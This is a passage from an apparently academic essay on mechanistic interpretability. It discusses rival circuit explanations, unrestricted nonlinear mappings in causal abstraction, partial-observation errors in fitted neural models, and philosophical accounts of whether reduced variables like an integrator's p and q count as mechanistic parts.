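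These totals overstate how much the competing explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list everything the second search found for one XOR network. Four of 56 formulas passed, in 12 assignments, but the first layer has the same interpretation in all 12. One unit distinguishes "both inputs are 1" from everything else, and the other two distinguish "neither is 1". Two of the formulas use the same units and differ only in which state of a unit counts as true.

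The first search produced more substantial disagreements in the same network. One circuit has 24 interpretations. In half of them, a certain first-layer unit computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". Both fit because the unit has three levels of activity, for zero, one or two inputs equal to 1, and a threshold can go in either gap between them. The second search accepted only "neither" (or its opposite, "at least one") for this unit. The comparison isn't exact, because the second search tested the whole network instead of an isolated circuit, but it suggests that interventions can eliminate many interpretations that fit the ordinary activity.

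Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For predicting or controlling the network, several explanations may serve equally well. If uniqueness matters, the existing criteria are too weak, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. They doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest adopting stricter criteria that account for all of the network's states and justify whatever an explanation omits, or testing each explanation in several complementary ways. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

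The pragmatic answer is reasonable as long as the competing reductions give the same predictions in the cases that matter to the user. It fails when someone uses one reduction to predict the effect of a new intervention and another reduction gives a different prediction.

### A mapping that can match anything

The rivals so far used simple mappings, with thresholds on the activity of units. More flexible mappings allow many more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the mapping, a network matches every algorithm for its task perfectly under interchange interventions if it meets five conditions:

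1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

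The conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof constructs a mapping that works like a lookup table. It first gives each state new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole state. A single coordinate can then stand for any step of the algorithm, because the state determines the input and the input determines the step. Swapping that coordinate between two runs creates a combination that never occurs normally, since its coordinates now identify different states. The mapping must convert this combination back into network activity, but nothing restricts which activity it uses. We can therefore choose a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

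*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the trick with a toy example. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to answer 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then answers 1 if they are equal. The actual network has two internal units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but no other unit uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂.

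The mapping sets B₁ to D₁ and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ always has the right value, although no unit in the network computes it. We then take B₁ from a source run and put it into a base run, holding B₂ fixed.

| | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with only D₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

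The output in the third row matches the algorithm's prediction, and neither original run gave that output. But changing D₁ alone has no effect, and to hold B₂ fixed, the mapping had to change D₂, which contains the answer. The mapping therefore did the comparison that the network should do according to the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. On a small network trained on the same two-pair task, they compared rotations, as used in distributed alignment search, with a nonlinear mapping computed by an invertible neural network. With rotations, the match to the algorithm became much worse in the third layer, but the nonlinear mapping matched almost perfectly in every layer. It also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, stayed near 50% with every mapping. Sutter and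 colleagues attribute this to the mapping network being too small.

They then tested the Pythia language models on a task that Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2, in which the model chooses between two names. The nonlinear mapping scored 100% at every model size before the models were trained. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model can't do the task. The mapping must have supplied the computation. In the 410-million-parameter model, a sufficiently complex mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at about step 3,000. The scores for rotations followed the model's own performance more closely.

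### Which mappings to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping, for example by requiring it to be linear. That rules out the toy example, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ shows whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues note that linearity is plausible because later parts of a system can easily read out linearly encoded information. They know of no nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but they cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence nonlinearly, with a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. A search limited to linear mappings could miss those variables.

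Requiring linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so rotations may also learn part of the task. And the competing explanations of the XOR networks used nothing more complicated than thresholds.

Another option is to prefer simple mappings. Researchers who train probes have long faced the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can compute a quantity itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that these researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. One can at least report scores for mappings of increasing complexity on both the trained network and an untrained one. If a mapping scores as well on the untrained network, its score is no evidence about what training produced.

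Generalisation is a more demanding test. Sutter and colleagues' mapping worked on new examples with names it had seen in training, but failed on names it had not seen. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a way that a lookup table could not handle.

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, even if the mapping is contrived, because we can still use the mapping to work out how to change the network's behaviour in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a good explanation usually also has to generalise, because we want to know what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a network compares shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, it should also handle up and down arrows once it can tell them apart. A mapping that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason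 to expect this. They cite Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear mappings helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

On this view, we can control a network through a mapping without learning how the network normally reaches its answers. In the toy example, the two-step algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap made through the mapping, but wrongly suggests that disturbing D₁ would change the output.

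Reduced variables need similar restrictions, because an unrestricted mapping can make any network look one-dimensional. Suppose two units have activations 0.12 and 0.34. Interleaving their digits gives 0.1324, a single number from which we can recover both. That number's next value depends only on its present value and the input, so it is exactly autonomous, and the same method works for a thousand units. But its update rule has to unpack the digits, run the entire network and pack the results again. A useful reduction therefore needs a mapping and an update rule that are together much simpler than the network.

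### Fitting a model to only some of the units

Competing reductions can also arise when some units are not recorded. Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network to reproduce recordings from part of a brain, then analyse it to learn about the brain circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) show that a model fitted to part of a network can acquire attractors that the full network lacks.

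A short feedforward chain of four units shows why. At every step, each unit passes its value to the next and keeps none of it, and the last unit's value leaves the chain. A fifth unit, y, takes the sum of the four values from the previous step. A pulse of 1 arrives at the first unit at step 0.

| Step | Chain | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
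| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone who records only y from step 1 to step 4 will find that it never changes, whatever the size of the pulse, so the rule "y stays the same" fits perfectly. Under this rule, every value of y is a resting state, as on a line attractor. But the full network has no loops, and its only resting state without input is zero. The chain keeps supplying y with the same value, so the apparent memory is entirely leakage from unrecorded units.

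Recording more trials of the same length wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a longer trial would, because y falls to zero at step 5. Disturbing y would also reveal it. If we add 0.5 to y at step 2, the fitted rule predicts that y will stay at 1.5, but in the network y returns to 1 at the next step.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar error in a simulated zebrafish, whose true wiring the researchers knew. One fitted model largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and relied on spurious recurrent activity within the second group. The researchers gave another model a list of which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths, and it recovered the sign and relative size of the interactions. When they pushed both models into a saturated state, the model without the list oscillated in a way the true circuit did not,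 while the model with it closely followed the true circuit's return from that state. Partial knowledge of the wiring can therefore rule out a model that activity data alone might not rule out.

Recording too few neurons can cause errors even when the form of the equations is known. Dinc and colleagues considered an ideal case in which an analyst knows the exact weights linking each recorded neuron to the latent variables. Even then, the dynamics reconstructed from a very small sample of neurons could differ greatly from the true ones.

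Agreement between fitted models doesn't show that they are correct either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models trained on the current and voltage of a neuron described by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Adding current branches to the models made the fits vary less, but did not establish that the models had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

We can avoid this problem in an artificial network because we can record every unit. It still arises if we fit a model to only one layer or keep only a few principal components of the activity. The y in the chain could equally be a principal component or a unit.

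### Choosing among the survivors

In *Position* (2026), McCormick argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in high-dimensional data, so accurate predictions and a coherent story are not enough to identify the mechanism. To choose between rival mechanisms, we need a case where their predictions differ.

1. Remove duplicates. If a change of axes or a swap of the labels 0 and 1 turns one explanation into another, count them as one.
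2. Work out what each remaining explanation predicts for a wide range of inputs and interventions, and look for a disagreement. Good places to look are longer runs, damage to one part, inputs that separate quantities which usually vary together, and new combinations of values that each occur in normal runs.
3. Write down the predictions, then run the test on the original network, not on a fitted model.
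4. Discard the explanations that fail, and repeat the search with those that remain.
5. If no available test separates them, report a tie and list the inputs and interventions tried.

Two of the XOR circuit's 24 interpretations agree about every unit except the output. In one, the output is 1 whenever the first unit of the second layer is 0. In the other, the second unit must also be 1. Both fit because no ordinary input sets both units to 0. But the first unit is 0 when exactly one input is 1, and the second is 0 when both inputs are 1, so we can set both to 0 by copying each value from a different run. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0.

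Damaging the network can serve the same purpose, as it did for the clock and pizza methods. With only one circle left, the network made errors that only the pizza formula predicted. Interventions can also help when we fit a model to recordings. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data that include interventions determine the hidden variables up to a change of axes and a shift, so the remaining rival models differ only in their coordinates. This result holds even if some recording channels are missing on each trial.

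In some cases, several reductions will still fit equally well. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. If we consider only cases where the inputs are equal, causal abstraction may not reveal which one causes the output. An experimenter working with a brain may have no way to set two such variables to different values. For example, we can't tell from existing recordings from monkeys whether context changes the inputs or the recurrent dynamics.

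When several explanations tie, researchers should also report what the surviving ones have in common. In the XOR network, the first-layer units distinguish the same things under all 12 assignments. Researchers can report that part of the mechanism and leave open which of the four formulas best describes the remaining steps.

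## Whether the reduction counts as a mechanistic explanation

Even if a reduction correctly predicts what a network will do, including after damage, it may not explain the behaviour mechanistically. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. People could accept all of a two-variable model's predictions and still disagree about whether its variables are parts of the network.

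The context-dependent integrator is a good test case because its reduction has only two variables, p and q. The variable p is the position on the line that stores the running total, and q is a displacement that shifts p by kq as it decays. The cue sets k.

### Finding the operations and where they happen

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies that scientists use to discover mechanisms. Decomposition means breaking a system into parts and its behaviour into simpler operations. Localisation means working out which part carries out each operation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies both strategies to deep networks.

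The integrator's behaviour is easy to break down into operations. The network has to store a total, select the relevant evidence, switch the selection when the cue changes, and produce a choice. Finding where these operations happen is harder. If most units contribute to both p and q, as is common in trained networks, no separate group of units stores the total. The switching is easier to locate. Valente and colleagues silenced two groups of units and found that each group mattered in only one context.

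So if a location has to be a set of units, localisation works for the switching but not for the storage. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, a 2026 conference abstract, concludes that localisation fails for variables that exist only at the population level, because many neurons respond to several things at once. Rabiza's version is more permissive. Scientists often infer a component from its function without observing it directly, and he notes that mechanists still count it as a part. They must show that something in the system performs the function.

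### Mapping the equations onto the network

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables should correspond to components, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those components. Philosophers call this the 3M (model-to-mechanism mapping) requirement.

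The variables p and q can be calculated from the units by formula, so they meet the requirement if a weighted sum can be a component. The number k is more of a problem because, if an analyst just fits one value for each context, nothing in the model corresponds to whatever changes k in the network.

Suppose q affects p through two groups of units, the first pushing p in the same direction as q and the second in the opposite direction. The strength of each push depends on how steep the units' nonlinear function is at their current activity, and the cue changes that steepness. When motion is relevant, the strengths are 0.75 and 0.25, so k is 0.5. When colour is relevant, the strengths swap, so k is -0.5.

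| Network | k when motion is relevant | k when colour is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First group silenced | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Second group silenced | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A motion pulse permanently shifts p by 0.5 + k, and a colour pulse shifts it by 0.5 − k. When the first group is silenced and motion is relevant, k is −0.25. A motion pulse then shifts p by 0.25 and a colour pulse by 0.75, so the network mostly follows colour, the wrong signal. When colour is relevant, colour still dominates. Silencing the second group has the opposite effect. Valente and colleagues found selective failures of this kind, so a model that includes the two groups meets the 3M requirement much better than one that only has a fitted k.

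Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a similar standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. A program that ignores the irrelevant signal from the start could make the same choices as the integrator, but none of its steps would match the way an irrelevant pulse first moves p and then loses its effect as q decays.

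A reduction deliberately leaves out most of the network's activity, so it is unclear what should count as a close match. A reduction can capture most of the variance and still be a bad explanation, because the output may depend on directions with little variance, as it does in one of Schuessler and colleagues' networks. It would be better to require the reduction to match the activity that affects later steps.

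### Changing the part and changing the behaviour

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test called mutual manipulability: changing a part of a mechanism should change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. The variable p passes, because adding to p mid-trial makes one choice more likely, and running the network on a trial with strong evidence changes p. The displacement q also passes, because a pulse changes q and q then changes the total.

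A direction that plays no role in the network's normal operation can also pass the test. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the direction halfway between the first two units passes both halves. Activity along it varies with the input because of the first unit, and pushing activity along it changes the output because of the second. Yet in normal operation only the third unit carries the input to the output.

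The test is weaker for directions than for single units because an analyst can construct a direction by combining one component that responds to the task with another that affects the output. Detecting such a direction requires checking that the same activity both varies in normal runs and affects the output.

### When the remaining detail makes no difference

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) starts from the minimal condition that X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. This condition doesn't require X to be a physical part, so a weighted sum of activations can be a cause.

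Many causal claims meet this condition, and some explain more than others. Suppose a pigeon pecks at targets of any shade of red. Then "scarlet targets cause pecking" is true, but "red targets cause pecking" gives a fuller account of when the pigeon pecks. Woodward calls this advantage proportionality. Similarly, "p was above zero" gives a fuller account of the integrator's final choice than "p was 1.3". Earlier in the trial, the exact value of p matters, because later evidence can more easily reverse a small total.

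Woodward's account of autonomy comes close to the closure condition for reduced variables. He calls low-level variables conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given some high-level variables, when:

1. Interventions on either set of variables can change the outcome.
2. If the high-level variables stay fixed, no further change to the low-level ones affects the outcome.

For a network, the low-level variables are the units' activations. The second condition is the same as the earlier leakage test. Woodward defines irrelevance in terms of interventions, so measuring closure from recordings alone can't establish irrelevance.

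Whether something is irrelevant depends on the outcome. Three states of the integrator illustrate this when motion is relevant, k is 0.5 and no more evidence arrives.

| State | p | q | p + 0.5q | p one time unit later | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

States A and B have the same p but different final totals, so q is relevant given p. States A and C have the same p + 0.5q and the same final total, so q is irrelevant to the final total given this combination. But q still affects p one time unit later. If the network has to respond at that moment and its output depends on p, explaining the size of the output takes two variables. The useful combination also changes with the context, becoming p − 0.5q when colour is relevant, so a single explanation for both contexts needs both p and q.

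If the reduced variables are autonomous and alone determine the output, all the other activity is irrelevant to every later output. But the other activity can also be irrelevant when the reduced variables aren't autonomous. For example, leakage too small to change the sign of the final total doesn't affect the choice, even though it makes the path of p harder to predict.

Woodward also distinguishes conditional irrelevance from multiple realisability, the idea that several low-level states can produce the same high-level state. Many patterns of activity in the integrator have the same p and q, but autonomy also requires that all patterns with the same p and q lead to the same outcome.

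Woodward acknowledges that complete irrelevance of the low-level details may be uncommon, and allows weaker versions in which they rarely matter, or don't matter within the range of values most likely to occur. De facto autonomy is this weaker kind of irrelevance. *Autonomy generalised* extends his idea to dynamics and allows autonomy to be partial, so that some low-level details matter and others don't.

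Woodward recommends including the details that matter. He expects an explanation that combines psychological and neurobiological variables to be better than a purely psychological one wherever the neurobiological variables still make a difference. By the same reasoning, the best account of the integrator would probably combine p and q with the two groups of units that change k. The best account of Hawes and Nolan's agent on the track would include the weaker modes that correct the location estimate.

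Woodward claims only that a high-level explanation is no worse for a given outcome than a complete low-level one that somebody could actually produce. This matters for artificial networks because anyone with the weights can run the full computation.

### Whether a direction can be a part

The most natural objection is that the parts of a mechanism should be separate. One can take a gear out of a clock, but p and q involve the same units, so removing the units that store p also affects q.

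Woodward's criterion for distinct variables suggests a reply. Two variables are fully distinct if every combination of their values is logically possible, even if some combinations never occur. With two units, let p be the sum of their activations and q the difference. Raising both activations by 1 raises p by 2 and leaves q unchanged, while raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 raises q by 2 and leaves p unchanged. So p and q are distinct even though they are computed from the same units.

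The two units together determine p at any moment, so p can't change while both stay fixed, and it is not distinct from them. Woodward holds that variables that are not distinct can't cause one another. The current value of p therefore doesn't cause the current activity of the units that make it up, but it can still help cause what they do next.

Another objection is that directions are too easy to find to count as parts of a mechanism, because the plane of p and q evolves on its own whichever axes we choose within it. This is a good reason to treat the plane as the part, and p and q as coordinates on it, unless the weights or interventions favour particular axes.

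Several writers accept that a mechanism's parts can be distributed. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define a functionally relevant component as any unit or structure that serves a specific function, and explicitly include distributed representations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity at one level and explain it by ion channels at another, and neither level is more mechanistic than the other.

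Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, also understand mechanistic modelling in terms of parts, organisation and activities, but argue for taking abstraction seriously. They propose an expanded mapping requirement, 3M++, to help choose the level of abstraction. They consider certain neural network models good examples of mechanistic models, even though critics worry that these models don't help us understand how the brain works.

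Causal abstraction offers a more formal defence. If the effects of intervening on p in a high-level model match those of intervening on the corresponding direction in the network, the network implements the model, and p is real to the extent that the effects match. The strength of this defence depends on how tightly the mapping between model and network is restricted, because an unrestricted mapping can perform the computation itself.

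The case for abstract parts is stronger in artificial networks than in brains. A neuron is a cell with a boundary, but a unit in a network is usually one entry in an array of numbers, so there is less reason to think of units as the physical parts. There is even less reason to treat the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream as parts, because the choice of axes is arbitrary.

Units have a special role wherever a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In the illustration, the cue changes k by changing how steep that function is for particular units, and a description in terms of p and q alone can't show how this happens. So the integrator's total is a good candidate for a distributed part, but an explanation of the switch between contexts has to refer to units.

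Anyone who insists that a part must occupy its own region will reject p, whatever the experiments find. Williams and colleagues point out that much of the wider debate about mechanistic explanation depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. But a distributed direction must still meet a demanding empirical standard, because it has to affect the behaviour through the same activity that varies in normal runs.

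### Explaining without a mechanism

Some philosophers think that a model like the integrator's can explain without describing a mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that a dynamical model she analyses doesn't fit the mechanist framework. She treats it as a minimal model, which leaves out the details that distinguish very different systems in order to explain a behaviour they share. Ross also disputes Kaplan and Craver's claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail.

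For example, someone might ask why many networks with different weights can all accumulate evidence. A good answer is that in each network, activity along one direction neither grows nor decays, while activity along the others decays. Listing one network's weights would not answer the question. But those weights may well matter if someone asks why that network made an error on a particular trial.

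Woodward's discussion of the ideal gas law suggests how to reconcile this with causal explanation. Systems with very different microscopic physics can follow the law if they share certain general features. Those features explain how real gases behave because real gases have them, regardless of what other systems are possible. Similarly, the line explains how a network accumulates evidence only if that network has the line. Finding the line in other networks shows that the explanation is general, but the network being explained still has to be tested.

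In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) argues that computational explanation in neuroscience is distinct from mechanistic explanation, and that some successful work poses problems for the 3M requirement. *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) challenges the mechanists' attempt to absorb psychological models, which use different basic concepts from neuroscientific models and are tested differently.

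Chirimuuta's later work (2018) raises the possibility that we can use some models to work out how things would have been different without citing causes. In the earlier integrator example with 100 noisy pulses, even a network that added them perfectly was wrong on 16% of trials. If the pulses are independent and the two answers equally likely, no other way of using the same evidence does better. This limit follows from probability theory, so it explains why no amount of training could remove the errors, without mentioning any part of the network. It doesn't explain how the network adds the pulses or why it might do worse than the limit.

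A sharper worry is that the reduced variables only redescribe the computation. Suppose an analyst defines a variable as the output just before the final threshold, then explains a rightward choice by saying that the variable was positive. This explains almost nothing, because the variable is nearly the same thing as the choice. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the re-description fallacy, in which someone points out that a language model only predicts the next token or multiplies matrices, as if this settled how the model produces its answers.

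*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* responds to the worry about population variables with two cases, including the context-dependent integration that Mante and colleagues studied. It argues that the models predict how the computation would change if researchers intervened on the inputs and on the population variables themselves. Researchers can change one variable while holding others fixed, which they could not do if the variables were only names for the behaviour.

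This is a good reply for p and q. The model predicts that an irrelevant pulse first moves the total and then loses its effect. It also predicts how large a trace the pulse leaves if k is slightly off. Neither prediction follows from saying that the network adds up the relevant evidence. The worry is justified for a curve drawn through recorded activity with no rule for how activity moves along it, because such a curve supports no predictions of this kind.

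Whether the explanation is also causal depends on which account of computational explanation one accepts. Brun compares several of them in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* and concludes that many, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations. The integrator's equations largely meet Woodward's criteria, whether or not p and q also count as parts.

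### What brain experiments contribute

In an artificial network, researchers can set p to any value. If nobody could do the same in a brain, it would be harder to argue that the brain's population variables are causes. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd et al., 2024) addressed this by using stimulation to push neural activity along and across a line attractor. If activity lies on such a line, a push along it should last and a push away from it should fade. A model that only summarised ordinary recordings could get both predictions wrong.

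Sadtler and colleagues (2014) used a brain-computer interface to compare learning inside and outside the usual patterns of activity. The limits they found on learning suggest that these patterns reflect something about the circuit, but don't show that a few variables evolve on their own.

*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) tested something closer to autonomy. When monkeys reach for a target, population activity in the motor cortex rotates in a few dimensions, as if the region generated the pattern by itself. Suresh and colleagues asked whether the same holds for grasping. Monkeys kept their arms still while a robotic arm brought objects to their hands, so only the hand had to move. The researchers compared this activity with recordings from other monkeys as they reached.

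They tried to predict how activity would change from its current values along the first ten principal components, which worked far less well for grasping than for reaching. They also measured tangling, which is high when activity moves in very different ways from similar states. If the current state determines what happens next, tangling should be low. During reaching, activity in the motor cortex was much less tangled than the movement of the arm. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand, and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex, which mainly responds to signals from the body.

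A third test used LFADS, a method that can infer hidden dynamics even when they are nonlinear. LFADS helped a decoder reconstruct reaching movements more accurately, raising R² from 0.57 to 0.93. It helped very little for grasping, however many hidden dimensions the researchers allowed.

The results don't rule out autonomous variables in grasping. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics might have far more dimensions than their samples of neurons could reveal. Grasping may also involve more input from other regions, or input that disrupts the motor cortex's own dynamics more. Reduced variables can depend on the network's input and still be autonomous, so a few variables in the motor cortex could still be enough if someone measured that input. LFADS did no better when the researchers allowed for external inputs, but it had to infer those inputs from the recorded activity.

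Finding a region involved in a behaviour isn't enough to explain it. The motor cortex takes part in both reaching and grasping, but a few variables describe its activity well during reaching and not during grasping. Woodward's account allows for this difference because it makes irrelevance depend on the behaviour being explained. Mechanists can accept the difference too, if the mechanism for grasping includes regions that send input to the motor cortex.

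### Whether a component has to be interpretable

People who ask whether a component is interpretable may be asking about its causal role, its representational content, or whether people can understand it. A component has a causal role if it makes a specific difference to what happens next. It has representational content if it stands for something, such as the evidence so far. People understand it if they know what it does and can use that knowledge to make predictions.

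The integrator's q has a clear causal role, but it is harder to specify what it represents. Motion pulses raise q and colour pulses lower it, so it could be described as recent motion minus recent colour. But the network never seems to use q as a measure of that difference, since a positive q raises the total when motion is relevant and lowers it when colour is relevant.

Following Harding (2023), Millière and Buckner give three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. The total p plausibly meets all three. It carries information about past evidence, it determines the choice, and noise can make it positive when the evidence was negative overall. The last condition is harder to apply to q, because it is unclear what would count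 as an error. If q represents only its most recent causes, a disturbance could make it wrong, but calling it wrong wouldn't help explain the choice.

Williams and colleagues separate a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries the content, from the content itself. The word "feature" often refers to both, so a researcher who has found a direction may seem to have found its meaning too. A direction can be the vehicle for the total even if researchers disagree about whether the content is "evidence for rightward motion" or "tendency to choose right". An experiment that moves p and changes the choice can't settle the disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same result.

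The accounts differ in what they require of a component or an explanation.

| Account | Causal role | Representational content | Intelligibility to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and localisation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Kaplan and Craver's mapping | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Mutual manipulability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Woodward | Required | Not required | Not required, but someone has to produce the explanation |
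| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Required | Required, since they explain networks as computing over representations | A separate conjecture |
| Williams and colleagues | Required | A common working assumption, which they want to examine | An aim of the research |
| Kästner and Crook | Required | Not always required | Required |

Woodward thinks it isn't enough for an explanation to exist in principle. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. An explanation had to show what superconductivity depended on, and nobody had yet produced one. But Woodward allows that an explanation could be written out in full and still be too hard for people to follow.

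A neural network's weights are like Feynman's fundamental theory. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write an entire language model as a single enormous function, but that this by itself would be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. Running the function gives the right output every time, but one would still have to work out which changes would have altered that output.

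Kästner and Crook also want explanations that people can understand and that cover how the whole system works, so that people can anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

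By this standard, an account of p and q could explain a network that only integrates evidence. But a subspace that controls one answer in a language model would be only a small part of the explanation they want, however well it did on its tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. They separately assume that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that the project would be intractable without this assumption. They also warn that compression doesn't guarantee understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original data but usually no easier to understand.

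The same can happen with a reduction. Krause and colleagues' 15 operative dimensions for context-dependent integration, for example, are too many to work through by hand. If a model built on those dimensions predicts the effects of interventions and the remaining activity makes no difference, the model would explain the network's choices by Woodward's criteria. Kästner and Crook would still want an account, usable by a person without running the model, of how the 15 variables work together.
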